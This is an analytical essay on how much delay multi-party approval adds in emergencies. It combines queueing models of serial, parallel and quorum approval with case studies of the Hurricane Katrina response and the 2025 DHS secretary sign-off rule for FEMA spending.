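# How much time multi-party authorization costs in disasters, cyber attacks and security crises

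## What does requiring several approvals do to the speed of a decision?

Multi-party authorization requires two or more people or bodies to approve an action before it goes ahead. Governments use it for spending, public warnings, the deployment of soldiers and police, and changes to important computer systems. US missile crews follow an extreme version in which two operators each hold a launch key, and the key slots are too far apart for one person to reach both. Another approval ordinarily adds only some paperwork and a short wait, but in an emergency the wait itself can do harm. This worry became concrete in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024, when the regional flood alert reached phones after the water had already trapped people.

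The harm from waiting for approval depends on how long the approvers take, whether something else would have delayed the action anyway, and how fast the damage grows. It has to be weighed against whatever harm the approvers prevent. All of these can be expressed in simple formulas. One result is that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, getting two approvals can take less time than getting one.

### From detection to execution

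An emergency response has six steps. Someone detects the problem, someone drafts a request to act, the request reaches the people authorized to approve it (routing), they decide, their order goes to those who will carry it out, and those people execute it. Any step may involve software. "AI-mediated government action" here means public action in which an AI system detects, proposes, prepares or carries out a step.

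Authorization delay is the time people spend waiting for permission to act when everything else is ready. Execution time is the time they need to carry out the action once they have permission. The two are easy to confuse after a disaster because the public sees only that help came late.

Deciding may be only a small part of the delay. Google (2025) offers multi-party approval for sensitive actions in Vault, its tool for retaining and searching an organization's data. Approvers learn of a request by email, and the request expires after three days if nobody approves it. An administrator might need only a minute to read the request but leave it in the inbox for two days.

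Such a wait delays the response only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the earliest possible finish. Suppose a hospital must evacuate, the buses need 90 minutes to arrive, and an official needs 60 minutes to sign the order. If the buses may leave before the official signs, the authorization adds no delay, because the order is signed before they arrive. If the official takes two hours, it adds 30 minutes. If the official takes 60 minutes but no driver may leave the depot without the order, the whole wait is on the critical path, and the patients board after two and a half hours instead of one and a half.

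Let A be the time from request to permission, and P the time taken by other preparations made in parallel. The authorization delay is A − P if A is longer than P, and zero otherwise. A log of when officials made and approved a request shows only A. Calculating the delay also requires P, which usually means working out what would have happened if permission had come at once.

### Why officials must ask at all

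The case for adding an approver is that a single person can make a mistake or intend harm. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, gives several reasons for involving another person. Doing so catches mistakes and accidental policy breaches, and it discourages employees from misusing their access. It also forces an outside attacker either to compromise somebody else as well or to craft a request that passes inspection. It leaves a record for later investigation and reassures customers that nobody can change the system alone. All these reasons concern preventing wrongful actions, meaning those that a sound check would have stopped, such as a false alarm or a bad contract.

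The benefit of requiring approval depends on the approver being free to refuse, because an approver who signs every request adds the full delay without preventing anything. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk, and they call a system in which nobody can say no "of little value". They propose letting approvers escalate doubtful approvals to a security team afterwards, or having auditors independently check a share of them.

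Writers of security rules have long known that waiting for a second approval may be more dangerous than acting without one. Under a guide on STIG Viewer (2013), a site that publishes US Defense Department security requirements, organizations should not use dual authorization (approval by two people) when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response, because of "potential delays in obtaining secondary approvals". Tenable, a security company, reproduces a version of a similar control with the same flat exemption. The wording is softer in the current federal catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST. Under that wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, organizations are to consider the risk of dual authorization in such cases. Replacing the exemption with a weighing of risks seems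 sensible, since an emergency is also when a forged or mistaken order can do the most damage. But each organization has to weigh the risks itself, and the entry contains no method for doing so.

Two arrangements let people act in a crisis without stopping to get approval. Pre-delegation gives them permission in advance to act when stated conditions are met. Later ratification lets them act first and submit the action for approval within a fixed time. Engineers use something close to a combination of the two, which Barrett and colleagues call breakglass access. In an emergency, a user may bypass the authorization system completely, and colleagues review the use afterwards. At Google, this review typically happens within the team. The reviewers can criticize a wrongful action but may not be able to undo it. Barrett and colleagues caution that emergency access can become routine where the culture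 of review is weak.

### One after another, or all at once

In serial approval, approvers decide one after another, so their times add up. If each of n approvers takes m on average, the requester waits n × m on average, however their response times are distributed and even if those times are related.

Under parallel approval, the requester asks everyone at once, and the decision takes as long as the slowest required answer. A quorum rule requires approval from a set number of a larger group, such as any two of three. The time this takes depends on how the approvers' response times are distributed. The simplest assumption is that approvers answer independently and that their response times follow an exponential distribution, which means that an approver who has not yet answered has the same chance of answering in the next minute, however long the request has been waiting.

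Now count the answers as they come in. With n requests open, answers arrive n times as fast as they would from one person, so the earliest comes after m/n on average. That leaves n − 1 people, and since the time already spent makes no difference to them, the next answer takes a further m/(n − 1). Going on until the last person has replied gives an average of

m(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)

for everyone to approve. With a quorum of k the counting stops at the k-th answer, so the average is

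m(1/n + 1/(n − 1) + ... + 1/(n − k + 1)).

In *Efficient Redundancy Techniques for Latency Reduction in Cloud Systems*, Joshi, Soljanin and Wornell (2015) apply the same model to computing jobs that a system sends to n servers and treats as complete when any k of them have finished, and they illustrate it with two of three. They note that designers often care about the chance of an unusually long wait (the tail of the distribution) as well as the average wait. Both measures appear below for approvers who take 20 minutes on average.

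| Rule | Average wait (minutes) | Chance of waiting more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One named approver | 20 | 5.0% |
| Three approvers in series | 60 | 42.3% |
| All three in parallel | 36.7 | 14.2% |
| Any two of three | 16.7 | 0.7% |

The quorum is faster than a single named official, although it collects twice as many approvals, because it doesn't depend on any particular person. A single official may be asleep, on a plane or in another meeting, while the two-of-three rule is held up only when two officials are unavailable at once. The averages differ by only 3.3 minutes, but the figures in the right-hand column differ about sevenfold, and that column may matter more in an emergency.

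Some quorums are slower than a single official. Getting approval from three of five people takes 15.7 minutes on average, but three of four takes 21.7 and two of two takes 30. In large groups, a quorum is faster than a single official only if it needs fewer than about 63% of the members. Each person added to the pool also saves less time than the one before. If any two approvals suffice, the average falls from 16.7 minutes with three people to 11.7 with four and 9 with five.

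### When the response times are less convenient

Joshi and colleagues point out that exponential times are rare in practice. Download times measured on Amazon's storage service, for example, fitted an exponential time plus a fixed minimum. An approver who has to read a file before signing also has a minimum time. Suppose each approver needs 15 minutes to read and then a random time averaging 5 minutes, which keeps the mean at 20. Getting approval from any two of three then takes 19.2 minutes on average, and from all three in parallel 24.2. The quorum is now less than a minute faster than a single approver, and requiring all three adds only about four minutes.

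Response times outside office hours may follow the opposite pattern. Suppose an official answers within about 5 minutes on average nine times in ten, but is hard to reach one time in ten and then takes 155 minutes on average. The mean is again 20 minutes. Approval from any two of three officials now takes 7 minutes, while approval from all three in parallel takes 51, not much better than the 60 minutes of serial approval. Asking everyone at once helps little when one unreachable official can hold up the action. To choose a rule, an agency therefore needs to know how often its officials are out of reach, as well as their average response time.

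Independence is the more fragile assumption. *Non-Asymptotic Delay Bounds for (k,l) Fork-Join Systems and Multi-Stage Fork-Join Networks* (2015) compares one server with two servers, either of which may finish the job. The second server helps significantly when delays strike each server separately, but it helps less when a delay affects both in the same way, and the two-server system can then be slower than a single server. Officials can also be delayed together because it is three in the morning for all of them, a storm has taken down the telephone network, the file lacks a document that each of them wants to see, or they are all in the same crisis meeting. Sometimes one approver waits to see what another will do, which turns parallel approval back into serial approval without anyone having decided it.

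If all three officials always answered at the same moment, a decision would take 20 minutes whether it needed one, two or three approvals. A real group's times will fall between this and the figures in the table. A quorum whose members work in different buildings, on different shifts and over different networks should come closer to the figures in the table.

### The queue on the approver's desk

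A response time of 20 minutes presupposes that the official is free to look at the request. In an emergency many requests may reach the same desk. The standard model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that one official handles them in order of arrival, and that handling times are exponential. The average time from the arrival of a request to its answer is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

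with both measured in requests per day. Take an official who can handle 15 a day, so that a request takes a fifteenth of a day when nothing is ahead of it. With 12 arrivals a day the average request takes a third of a day. With 14 it takes a whole day, and with 14.9 it takes ten days. The last step multiplies the delay by ten for an increase in work of about 6%.

These are long-run averages, so they may not fit a short crisis. A queue that starts empty takes months to approach the average for 14 requests a day and far longer for 14.9. The formula works well for an office that has run close to capacity for years and already has a backlog when the emergency begins. If arrivals exceed capacity, there is no stable average, and the backlog grows for as long as the surge lasts. Twenty requests a day for five days leave about 25 unanswered, and the next request waits around 1.7 days.

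Queues also weaken the case for quorums, because a quorum multiplies the work. Suppose three officials can each handle 15 requests a day, and 12 requests arrive daily. If each request goes to one official, each official receives four a day and answers in an eleventh of a day on average. If every request goes to all three, each official receives 12 a day and the average rises to a third of a day. The remedy in Joshi and colleagues' model is to remove the remaining copies of a job from their queues as soon as enough servers have finished. An office can do the same by withdrawing the request from the third official as soon as two have signed, though somebody has to remember to do it.

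Even when leftover requests are cancelled, the best number of servers to ask depends on load. Joshi and colleagues studied jobs that need only one reply. When service times had a large fixed part, sending the job to every server was fastest under light load, and sending it to only one was fastest under heavy load. When times were highly variable, so that a long wait so far was a sign of a longer wait to come, sending it to every server was best under any load. Applied to officials, this suggests asking everyone when people are hard to reach, and dividing the requests among them when everyone has too much to read.

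### How harm grows with time

An hour of delay has no fixed price. Three patterns cover most emergencies.

Harm may grow steadily, as when a town is without drinking water and each hour does about as much harm as the one before. A delay of length d then causes c × d of harm, where c is the harm per hour, so the average delay is enough to work out the average harm. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, a study of how organizations approve projects, likewise assume that the cost of delay rises in proportion to the number of evaluations made one after another. Under this assumption, delay costs the least in a committee whose members judge simultaneously and the most in a hierarchy where every level must approve in turn. Their reasons for this cost are commercial: later profits are worth less, and a rival may win the patent in the meantime.

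Harm may also grow exponentially, as in the early phase of an epidemic or of malicious software that copies itself. If it doubles every 20 minutes, a 20-minute wait doubles it and an hour's wait multiplies it by eight. Variation in waiting times then increases the average harm, because the rare long waits add more harm than the short ones save. If one approver's waits are exponentially distributed with an average of 20 minutes, the harm grows by a factor of 3.3 on average, rather than the 2 that a fixed 20-minute wait would give. With three such approvers, the average factor is 2.0 if any two must approve, 6.5 if all three must approve and are asked at the same time, and about 35 if they are asked one after another. No outbreak keeps doubling forever, so the largest of these numbers is an overstatement, but the ranking of the rules stays the same.

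The harm may instead come all at once, at a deadline. An evacuation order keeps nearly all its value until the river covers the only road out, and has little after that. The expected harm from a delay is then the loss multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls within the delay. If the road floods in exactly one hour and the order is useful up to that minute, the right-hand column of the table above gives the chance of failure under each rule, which is 5% with one named official, 0.7% with any two of three, and 42.3% with three in series. A delay that ends well before the deadline, even a long one, does no harm.

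### What the approvals prevent

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, provides a theory of the benefits of requiring several approvals. It compares how fallible people decide in hierarchies, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, and in polyarchies, where approval from any one unit is enough. Their 1988 article added committees, in which at least k of n members must approve, so it also covers quorums.

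People in this theory make two kinds of error when they reject good projects and accept bad ones. If each of n approvers independently passes a good action with probability p, the chance that at least k of them approve it is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. The same formula applies to bad actions, with a lower p. For approvers who each pass 90% of good actions and 20% of bad ones, the formula gives the following results.

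| Rule | Good actions passed | Bad actions passed |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90% | 20% |
| Three in series | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 48.8% |

Three approvers in series stop nearly every bad action, but they also stop more than a quarter of the good ones. In an emergency a rejected evacuation is worse than a late one, so these rejections should be counted along with the delay. The two-of-three rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single official and, with the response times assumed earlier, a faster decision. It takes more effort, because all three committee members evaluate every proposal. A serial chain stops at the first refusal, so it needs an average of 2.71 evaluations for a good proposal and 1.24 for a bad one. Sah and Stiglitz accordingly find that hierarchies compare better with committees when evaluation is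 expensive, and add that accounting for delay may change this conclusion.

The best rule depends on the proposals that arrive, which Sah and Stiglitz summarize in one ratio, the total loss that the bad proposals would cause if all went ahead divided by the total gain from the good ones. A higher ratio calls for more approvals. With the percentages above, three approvers and no account taken of delay, requiring any two approvals is best when the ratio is between about 0.07 and 2.5. Below that range one approval is enough, and above it all three should be required. If nine proposals in ten are good, the ratio reaches 2.5 only when a bad action does about 23 times as much damage as a good one does good. Some government actions, such as launching a missile, meet that test, but I doubt that most disaster spending does.

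Approvers' errors, like their response times, may not be independent. Sah and Stiglitz show that if each approver judges both good and bad proposals correctly more often than not, each does best to vote on their own evidence, whatever the others do. But they assume that all the approvers want the same outcome, and the engineer with a manager at the desk has other concerns. Approvers may also share a source of error. Barrett and colleagues note that when all of them use the same centrally managed workstations, an attacker who can compromise one machine may be able to compromise several. Officials who read the same faulty forecast may likewise make the same mistake.

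A government also cannot eliminate mistakes by adding approvers. Moore and Shannon proved that enough unreliable relays can form a completely reliable network, but Sah (1991) observes that this requires an infinite number of relays, and therefore an infinite cost.

### When one more approver is worth the wait

The two sides can now meet in one condition. Consider an approver who joins the end of a serial chain. Among the actions that the existing approvers pass, let b be the share that are bad. The newcomer stops a share s of the bad actions and wrongly stops a share w of the good ones. A bad action does damage L, a good one is worth V, the extra wait costs H for each good action that still goes ahead, and each evaluation costs c. Adding a delay term to the profit equation of Sah and Stiglitz, the newcomer is worth having if

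b × s × L > (1 − b) × [w × V + (1 − w) × H] + c.

The left side is the damage prevented, and the right side is the good actions lost, the harm from delaying the other good actions, and the cost of the work.

Suppose the same approvers as before review 100 proposals, 90 good and 10 bad. The existing official passes 81 good actions and 2 bad ones. Of these, a second approver stops 8.1 good actions and 1.6 bad ones on average. Ignoring delay and effort, the second approval is worthwhile only if a bad action does more than 5.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. If good actions lose all their value after an hour and each approver takes 20 minutes on average, adding the second approver raises the chance of missing the deadline from 5% to about 20%. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit then rises from 5.1 to about 11.6.

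A third approver is harder to justify, because the first two leave few bad actions to catch. Even if delay does no harm, the multiple is about 23. If a new approver merely repeats the existing official's judgment, s is zero and no amount of possible damage justifies the wait.

H can also change sign. Suppose a rule requires both of two officials to approve, and the government adds a third official while still requiring only two approvals. The addition cuts the average wait from 30 minutes to 16.7 and raises the share of good actions that pass from 81% to 97.2%. But it also raises the share of bad actions that pass, from 4% to 10.4%.

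## How much of the failure after Hurricane Katrina was waiting for permission?

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana at about 6:10 a.m. on Monday, 29 August 2005. Floodwalls and levees around New Orleans gave way, and about 80% of the city flooded. Tens of thousands of people waited on roofs and overpasses and in the Superdome and the Convention Center, many of them for days. The White House's review put part of the blame on the Defense Department's approval process, but Pentagon leaders rejected this.

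Two congressional committees took evidence from both sides and published their findings in 2006. A House select committee wrote *A Failure of Initiative*. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs covered the armed forces in *Military Operations*, a chapter of its report, and the order of events in *Hurricane Katrina*, a timeline. The committees recorded the times of many requests, approvals and arrivals, so it is often possible to separate the wait for permission from other delays.

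### Who had to ask whom

Federal help in an American disaster normally follows a series of requests. A parish, as Louisiana calls its counties, asks the state for what it lacks. If the state cannot cope either, the governor asks the president for a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. The declaration makes federal money and staff available. State officials then send specific requests to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which assigns them to federal departments.

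A request for soldiers or military helicopters took a longer route and needed approval from six offices in turn, not counting the state's own. The House committee traced its path from FEMA's coordinating officer in the state to a Defense Department coordinating officer, then to a joint task force, to Northern Command (the military headquarters responsible for North America), to the secretariat of the Secretary of Defense, and to the Joint Directorate of Military Support, an office of the Joint Staff. The armed services received the task only after officials at each stage had checked that the military could do what the state wanted and that the law allowed it.

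Inside the Pentagon, the directorate judged each request on six criteria: its legality, the possible use of lethal force, the risk to troops, the cost, whether the mission was appropriate for the department, and the effect on readiness for other missions. It sent a recommendation to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a civilian office checked the request against policy, and the Secretary of Defense decided.

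The White House counted 21 steps and called the process "overly bureaucratic". General Richard Myers, the chairman at the time, said he did not know whether there were 21 steps, but if so, they took 21 seconds. The number of steps is a poor guide to speed. States lend each other personnel and equipment through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC). According to *Military Operations*, EMAC had a nine-step process, and the National Guard Bureau devised a 20-step one for sending Guard units to Katrina. The House committee still praised the compact for its speed.

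### Eight days

The times below are Central time.

| Date | Main events |
|---|---|
| Sat 27 Aug | Governor Kathleen Blanco of Louisiana requests an emergency declaration at 11:41 a.m., and President Bush issues it the same day |
| Sun 28 Aug | The mayor of New Orleans orders everyone to leave; governors request major disaster declarations, which Bush signs on Monday |
| Mon 29 Aug | Landfall; Coast Guard rescues begin in the afternoon; a FEMA official reports a levee breach in the evening |
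| Tue 30 Aug | The Pentagon gives Northern Command blanket authority to send forces; Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff declares an "incident of national significance" in the evening |
| Wed 31 Aug | The National Guard Bureau calls on every state for troops; Blanco and Bush discuss military help and who should command it |
| Thu 1 Sept | Buses begin to empty the Superdome at 10 a.m. |
| Fri 2 Sept | About 1,000 Guard soldiers secure the Convention Center around noon; the White House proposes a joint commander at 11:20 p.m. |
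| Sat 3 Sept | Blanco declines at 8:56 a.m.; Bush orders in 7,200 active-duty troops at 9:06; the evacuations of the Superdome and the Convention Center end at 1 p.m. and 6:30 p.m. |

Stafford Act authorization caused no delay. Bush had declared an emergency in Louisiana more than a day before landfall, so federal agencies already had legal authority to help when the levees broke.

### What happened to the main requests

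| Request | Asked | Approved | Fulfilled | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two helicopters to survey damage | Sun 28 Aug, 5 p.m. | Mon 29 Aug, 7 p.m. | Tue 30 Aug, by 1 p.m. | Authorization |
| Active-duty ground troops | Mon 29 Aug | Sat 3 Sept, 9:06 a.m. | From Sat 3 Sept | Authorization, unclear requests |
| Buses | Promised Mon 29 Aug, evening | Wed 31 Aug, about 1:30 a.m. | From Wed evening | Planning, missing information |
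| Military help with food, water and fuel | Thu 1 Sept by phone, Fri 2 Sept in writing | Fri 2 Sept, evening | First airlift Sat 3 Sept | Missing information, transport |

The helicopters are the clearest case of slow approval. The directorate took about a day to issue the order, which the Senate committee judged too slow for a disaster of that size. The crews left within hours of receiving their orders. But FEMA had asked for the helicopters to start work on Tuesday, and they reached Baton Rouge by 1 p.m. that day, so the wait for approval set back FEMA's schedule by at most a morning of flying.

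The military's wait for requests from FEMA may have mattered more. On Sunday afternoon Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, who would soon command the federal troops, asked which helicopters, boats and communications equipment the military could provide. Northern Command forwarded his question to the Joint Staff, which did nothing because FEMA had not yet asked for anything specific. Twelve hours after landfall, Northern Command's operations director told Honoré that he was still "somewhat hamstrung" by the Joint Staff's wish to wait for requests. The rule delayed preparations as well as action, so the military could do less while FEMA worked out what it needed.

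Blanco waited longest for federal troops. In a call on Monday she told Bush that Louisiana needed "everything you've got", and in the following days she asked for a total of 40,000 troops. Bush ordered the deployment more than four and a half days after that call. The 82nd Airborne Division, which supplied many of the soldiers, kept an advance element ready to deploy within 18 hours, and its commander reached New Orleans seven hours after the president's announcement. If Bush had given the order on Tuesday, soldiers could therefore have been on their way by Wednesday.

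The president's signature made less difference to other units. A brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division needed 72 hours to prepare vehicles that were under maintenance after returning from Iraq. Marine commanders had already directed a task force to begin moving on Friday, and their general said the president's order changed his plans only by adding a contingent from the West Coast.

The cause of the wait at the top is unclear because the White House refused to let the Senate committee interview its staff about the decision. The way the request was made may have contributed. The House committee could not establish where the request for active-duty forces originated. Louisiana officials said that the head of their National Guard had made it directly to Honoré, bypassing FEMA. Blanco later complained that people kept asking her whether she had requested this or that, which became "a very difficult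 little game".

Waiting for permission accounts for little of the delay in getting buses. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, promised Blanco 500 buses on Monday evening, but FEMA did not ask the Department of Transportation for any until more than a day later. The inquiries do not report that the order was waiting for anyone's approval during that time. According to the House committee, the first federal decision to obtain buses came on Tuesday, when Phil Parr, a FEMA official at the Superdome, saw the water reach the building and realized that floodwater would surround it.

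Officials in Washington could have known about the breach earlier. Marty Bahamonde, also of FEMA, had seen the broken levee from a helicopter on Monday evening and phoned Brown, but the White House treated the breach as unconfirmed for another 11 hours. A White House adviser maintained that confirmation would have changed nothing. The committee disagreed, because a breach means that more people have to leave. Water stops spilling over an intact levee when the surge recedes, but it keeps flowing through a breach until the water in the city is level with the lake. The committee also thought that planners could have placed buses outside the region before the storm, since FEMA had rehearsed for a flooded New Orleans the year before. After FEMA ordered buses, the first ones took most of a day to arrive, which was time spent carrying out the order rather than waiting for permission.

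FEMA could not keep up with the need for food and water, even though it had sent more truckloads than it did for all four major Florida hurricanes of 2004. On Thursday a FEMA official phoned the Pentagon and asked the military to take over logistics in Louisiana and Mississippi. The colonel who answered said that such a request would need a call between the two cabinet secretaries and a good deal of legal advice. FEMA reworded the request and had the formal version ready at 6:15 p.m. on Friday. The Pentagon had reported the Secretary of Defense's agreement by 7:41 p.m., less than an hour and a half after the written request but more than a day after the phone call.

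Northern Command's planners had started work before the request was official. They found that FEMA could not track its supplies in transit, that ready-to-eat meals came from only two facilities with limited loading space, and that trucks bound for Mississippi had gone to Louisiana. They then arranged to fly about 50,000 cases of meals into Gulfport over the weekend. One approval rule did obstruct deliveries. The Defense Logistics Agency apparently refused to load meals onto FEMA's transport because only Pentagon-approved carriers could take them, and it offered to arrange its own transport within 24 to 48 hours.

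Witnesses sometimes blamed the approval process for delays that had other causes. Some thought the Pentagon had been slow to approve a flight of water-rescue teams from California. But the Senate committee found that the acting deputy secretary had approved it by 11 a.m. on Tuesday, and that the aircraft then had nowhere suitable to land.

Both committees gave more weight to poor planning and missing information than to the approval process. The House committee stressed that Chertoff did not convene his group of senior advisers until roughly 36 hours after landfall, although forecasters had predicted a direct hit on New Orleans two days before the storm. The Senate committee thought the lack of information was a major reason for the Pentagon's late change of course, and noted that FEMA sent the Pentagon very few requests to approve in the first days.

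### Command of the Guard, and an unused annex

A governor commands her state's National Guard unless the president takes it into federal service. Guard soldiers under a governor may enforce the law, which federal troops generally may not do. On Friday night the White House proposed putting both forces in Louisiana under Honoré, who would have answered to Blanco for the Guard and to the president for the federal troops. Bush ordered in the federal troops ten minutes after Blanco declined the proposal.

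The House committee thought that settling who would be in command "may have slowed" the active-duty response. The timing is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. If the committee was right, the troops waited for an agreement that the president didn't need, since he sent them without it. Mississippi avoided the problem. Its governor saw no need for federal troops, and the units that came anyway took a supporting role to the state's National Guard.

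The federal response plan already had a catastrophic-incident annex under which agencies could send urgent resources before a state asked for them, and were not to let coordination with the state delay deployment. Chertoff was responsible for invoking the annex but never did. His department thought the annex was meant for disasters that strike with little or no notice. The House committee replied that the text mentioned short notice only as a possibility.

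On conference calls, Louisiana officials asked for specific supplies, but FEMA staff did nothing because they expected a written request to follow. This was a fairly pure case of authorization delay, and invoking the annex might have prevented it. Other FEMA staff stopped waiting and acted on their own initiative, hiring more than 100 ambulances that the state had not requested and flying food and water to stranded people.

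In another chapter, however, the House committee argued that the annex as written would have delayed active-duty forces even if Chertoff had invoked it, because it assumed that state and local commanders would still be able to absorb federal help. The annex could have removed the need for requests, but somebody would still have had to plan where the forces should go and who would direct them.

### Responders who did not wait

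The Coast Guard could act without waiting for permission and did much better than other responders, as we would expect if permission was the main obstacle. Its crews needed no specific orders in the first days because there were people to pick up throughout the region. One of its helicopters rescued two adults and an infant in 60-knot winds on Monday afternoon. By 20 September, the Coast Guard had organized the rescue or evacuation of 33,544 people.

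But the Coast Guard had other advantages. It had placed crews and aircraft outside the storm's expected path, and its standardized training allowed pilots who had never flown together to work without air traffic control. Its success therefore cannot show how much faster an Army unit would have been with the same freedom to act. Even with that freedom, Coast Guard crews had no reliable way to tell local authorities where they had set survivors down on dry ground, and some survivors went without food, water or shelter for long periods.

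The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) is a better test of how much waiting for permission slowed the response. Its member states settle liability, reimbursement and professional licensing in advance, and after Katrina most of them sent help before completing the documents. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, began buying and shipping water and ice for Mississippi while unsure whether he had a formal mission. *A Failure of Initiative* reproduces Northern Command's figures on how quickly the forces grew.

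| Date | National Guard in the area | Active-duty troops in the area |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Aug | 8,573 | 1,000 |
| 1 Sept | 13,113 | 3,000 |
| 3 Sept | 22,624 | 4,631 |
| 4 Sept | 30,188 | 10,952 |
| 8 Sept | 48,560 | 19,749 |

The number of active-duty troops more than doubled the day after Bush's order, so his permission clearly mattered. But the Guard also took more than a week to approach full strength, even though much of its paperwork was postponed. Part of that time passed before the nationwide call for troops on Wednesday, and much of the rest presumably went to assembling and moving soldiers. Those tasks would have remained even if the active-duty troops had been approved sooner.

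Ten days before landfall, the Secretary of Defense gave Northern Command advance permission to send coordinating officers and to let FEMA use military bases as staging areas. Both happened before the storm arrived. The permission did not cover the helicopters, which took a day to approve. On Tuesday morning Gordon England, the acting deputy secretary, gave Northern Command what he called a "blank check" for any forces it needed, which let it send them first and have the decisions ratified later. Local commanders already had the authority to save lives without asking.

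USS *Bataan*, a helicopter carrier, had followed the storm and was within 200 miles of New Orleans by Tuesday morning. Homeland Security officials had complained the day before that it had sailed without evident legal authority. The ship received orders to join the rescue at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and its helicopters were in the air by 5. If the crews could have flown that morning, they lost most of a day of rescues waiting for orders.

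Paul McHale, the assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense, argued that the military was by then acting ahead of the requests it received. On 5 September the Secretary of Defense approved seven requests estimated to cost $805 million, and McHale said many were already in progress. He had an interest in saying so, but FEMA witnesses confirmed that work had begun before formal approval, and the Senate committee found that the overwhelming majority of deployments preceded any request from FEMA or its parent department. Pentagon officials even drafted requests to their own department, which FEMA copied and sent back.

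McHale's evidence is persuasive for the period after England's order, but it has little bearing on Sunday and Monday, when the Joint Staff was still waiting to be asked. The order did not change the law or the department's basic powers, so its effect suggests that the earlier obstacle was partly that senior officials were reluctant to use the discretion they already had.

Acting without approval also caused problems. Honoré personally asked fellow generals for extra troops, so 8,800 active-duty troops deployed on an order for 7,200, and Northern Command struggled to track them. Some Marines landed in Mississippi without vehicles, so the Guard had to drive them to New Orleans. The general commanding the West Coast Marines had trouble finding work for them. At the Superdome, Parr had an evacuation plan ready on Wednesday morning when he learned that Honoré would carry out a different one, because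 Blanco had asked the military for help without FEMA's knowledge. By Parr's account, the change kept thousands of people waiting in the building for another 24 hours. If he was right, bypassing the normal channel delayed the evacuation by about as long as the directorate took to approve the two helicopters.

### Acting before a request after 2006

Congress responded in October 2006 with the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which amended the Stafford Act. Once the president has declared an emergency or a major disaster, the federal government may rush help without a specific request where necessary to save lives, prevent suffering or limit severe damage. Federal officials must notify the state and coordinate with it as far as they can, but they may not let this delay the delivery of critical resources.

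Much of this was already in the annex that Chertoff left unused, and the House committee believed that the Stafford Act had long allowed the federal government to act first. The reform made the power explicit, and a secretary no longer had to invoke a plan before it could be used. It also required FEMA to prepare standard assignments for other departments in advance, so officials would have less to draft and negotiate during a disaster.

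The declaration itself still usually required a governor's request, and the Secretary of Defense kept control of military forces. The power to act before a state asks also does not remove approvals within the federal government, such as those a 2025 rule added for FEMA's spending.

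## What happened when US disaster spending needed one more signature?

On 11 June 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, issued an order requiring her personal approval for every grant or contract above $100,000 in her department. The department includes FEMA, which does much of its spending in larger amounts. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, repealed the rule on 1 April 2026. Whistleblowers gave a Senate committee an internal tracker of FEMA's requests, which gives dates for many of the waits for approval.

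### A lower threshold and a longer chain

Before the threshold for Noem's review of awards was cut to $100,000, it was $25 million in March 2025 and $20 million in May, according to *$99,999 DHS Contracts Balloon Under Kristi Noem’s Directive*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Washington Post reporters calculated in *Internal memos hint at Mullin’s first changes as DHS secretary* that about 31% of the department's contracts since President Trump's inauguration exceeded $100,000, while only about 1% exceeded $25 million. Roughly thirty times as many contracts therefore needed the secretary's approval as under the March threshold.

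The existing reviews stayed in place. FEMA still approved projects above $1 million itself and notified the department, Congress and the White House. Under the new rule, approval was serial, and a request generally went from the office of FEMA's administrator to department headquarters and then to Noem. In her memo, she told staff to allow at least five days for her office's review.

ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that the secretary's office could expect more than 5,100 contract actions a quarter from the whole department. That is about 80 every working day, which would take one person nearly seven hours at five minutes each. Noem's adviser Corey Lewandowski said that three of her deputy chiefs of staff could also approve contracts, according to Axios' *The contracting mess Noem's leaving behind at DHS* (2026).

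### What the tracker recorded

Democratic staff on the Senate Homeland Security Committee analysed 1,062 FEMA requests in the tracker, which runs to 8 September 2025. They counted 1,034 as delayed or still pending. Noem had approved about 138 of the requests (13%), and those approvals took three weeks on average. For requests connected with the Texas floods of July 2025, the average was 12 days.

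The three-week average understates the typical wait because it leaves out requests that were still pending when the tracker ended. A request submitted on 1 August, for example, was included only if Noem approved it within 38 days.

The bias can be large. If requests arrived steadily over the 90 days and each pending request had the same small chance of approval every day, the true average wait would have to be about ten months for only 13% to be approved by the end. The approved requests would have waited only about four weeks on average. This is only an illustration, since Noem may have handled urgent requests first or cleared many old ones soon after 8 September. The minority staff say that some requests had been waiting since June, but the earliest submission date they give for a pending request is 28 July.

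FEMA submitted about 12 requests a day. By the queue formula given earlier, an office that could handle 12.05 a day would have taken 20 days on average to answer each one. Recorded approvals averaged only about 1.5 a day, so the backlog grew by about ten requests a day. At that rate of approval, the roughly 924 requests left in September would have taken about 20 months to clear, even if FEMA had submitted no more.

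For some requests, the tracker included the date by which FEMA wanted an answer, which makes it possible to roughly distinguish authorization delay from the total wait. In the table, a plus sign marks requests still pending on 8 September.

| Request | Submitted | Needed by | Approved | Total wait | Time past the date needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres, Texas floods | 3 July | 5 July, when funding lapsed | 10 July | 7 days | 5 days |
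| Support for rebuilding, Puerto Rico | 28 July | 1 September | Pending | 42+ days | 7+ days |
| Crisis counselling, Kentucky | 7 August | 14 August | Pending | 32+ days | 25+ days |
| Crisis counselling, Oklahoma | 10 August | 15 August | Pending | 29+ days | 24+ days |
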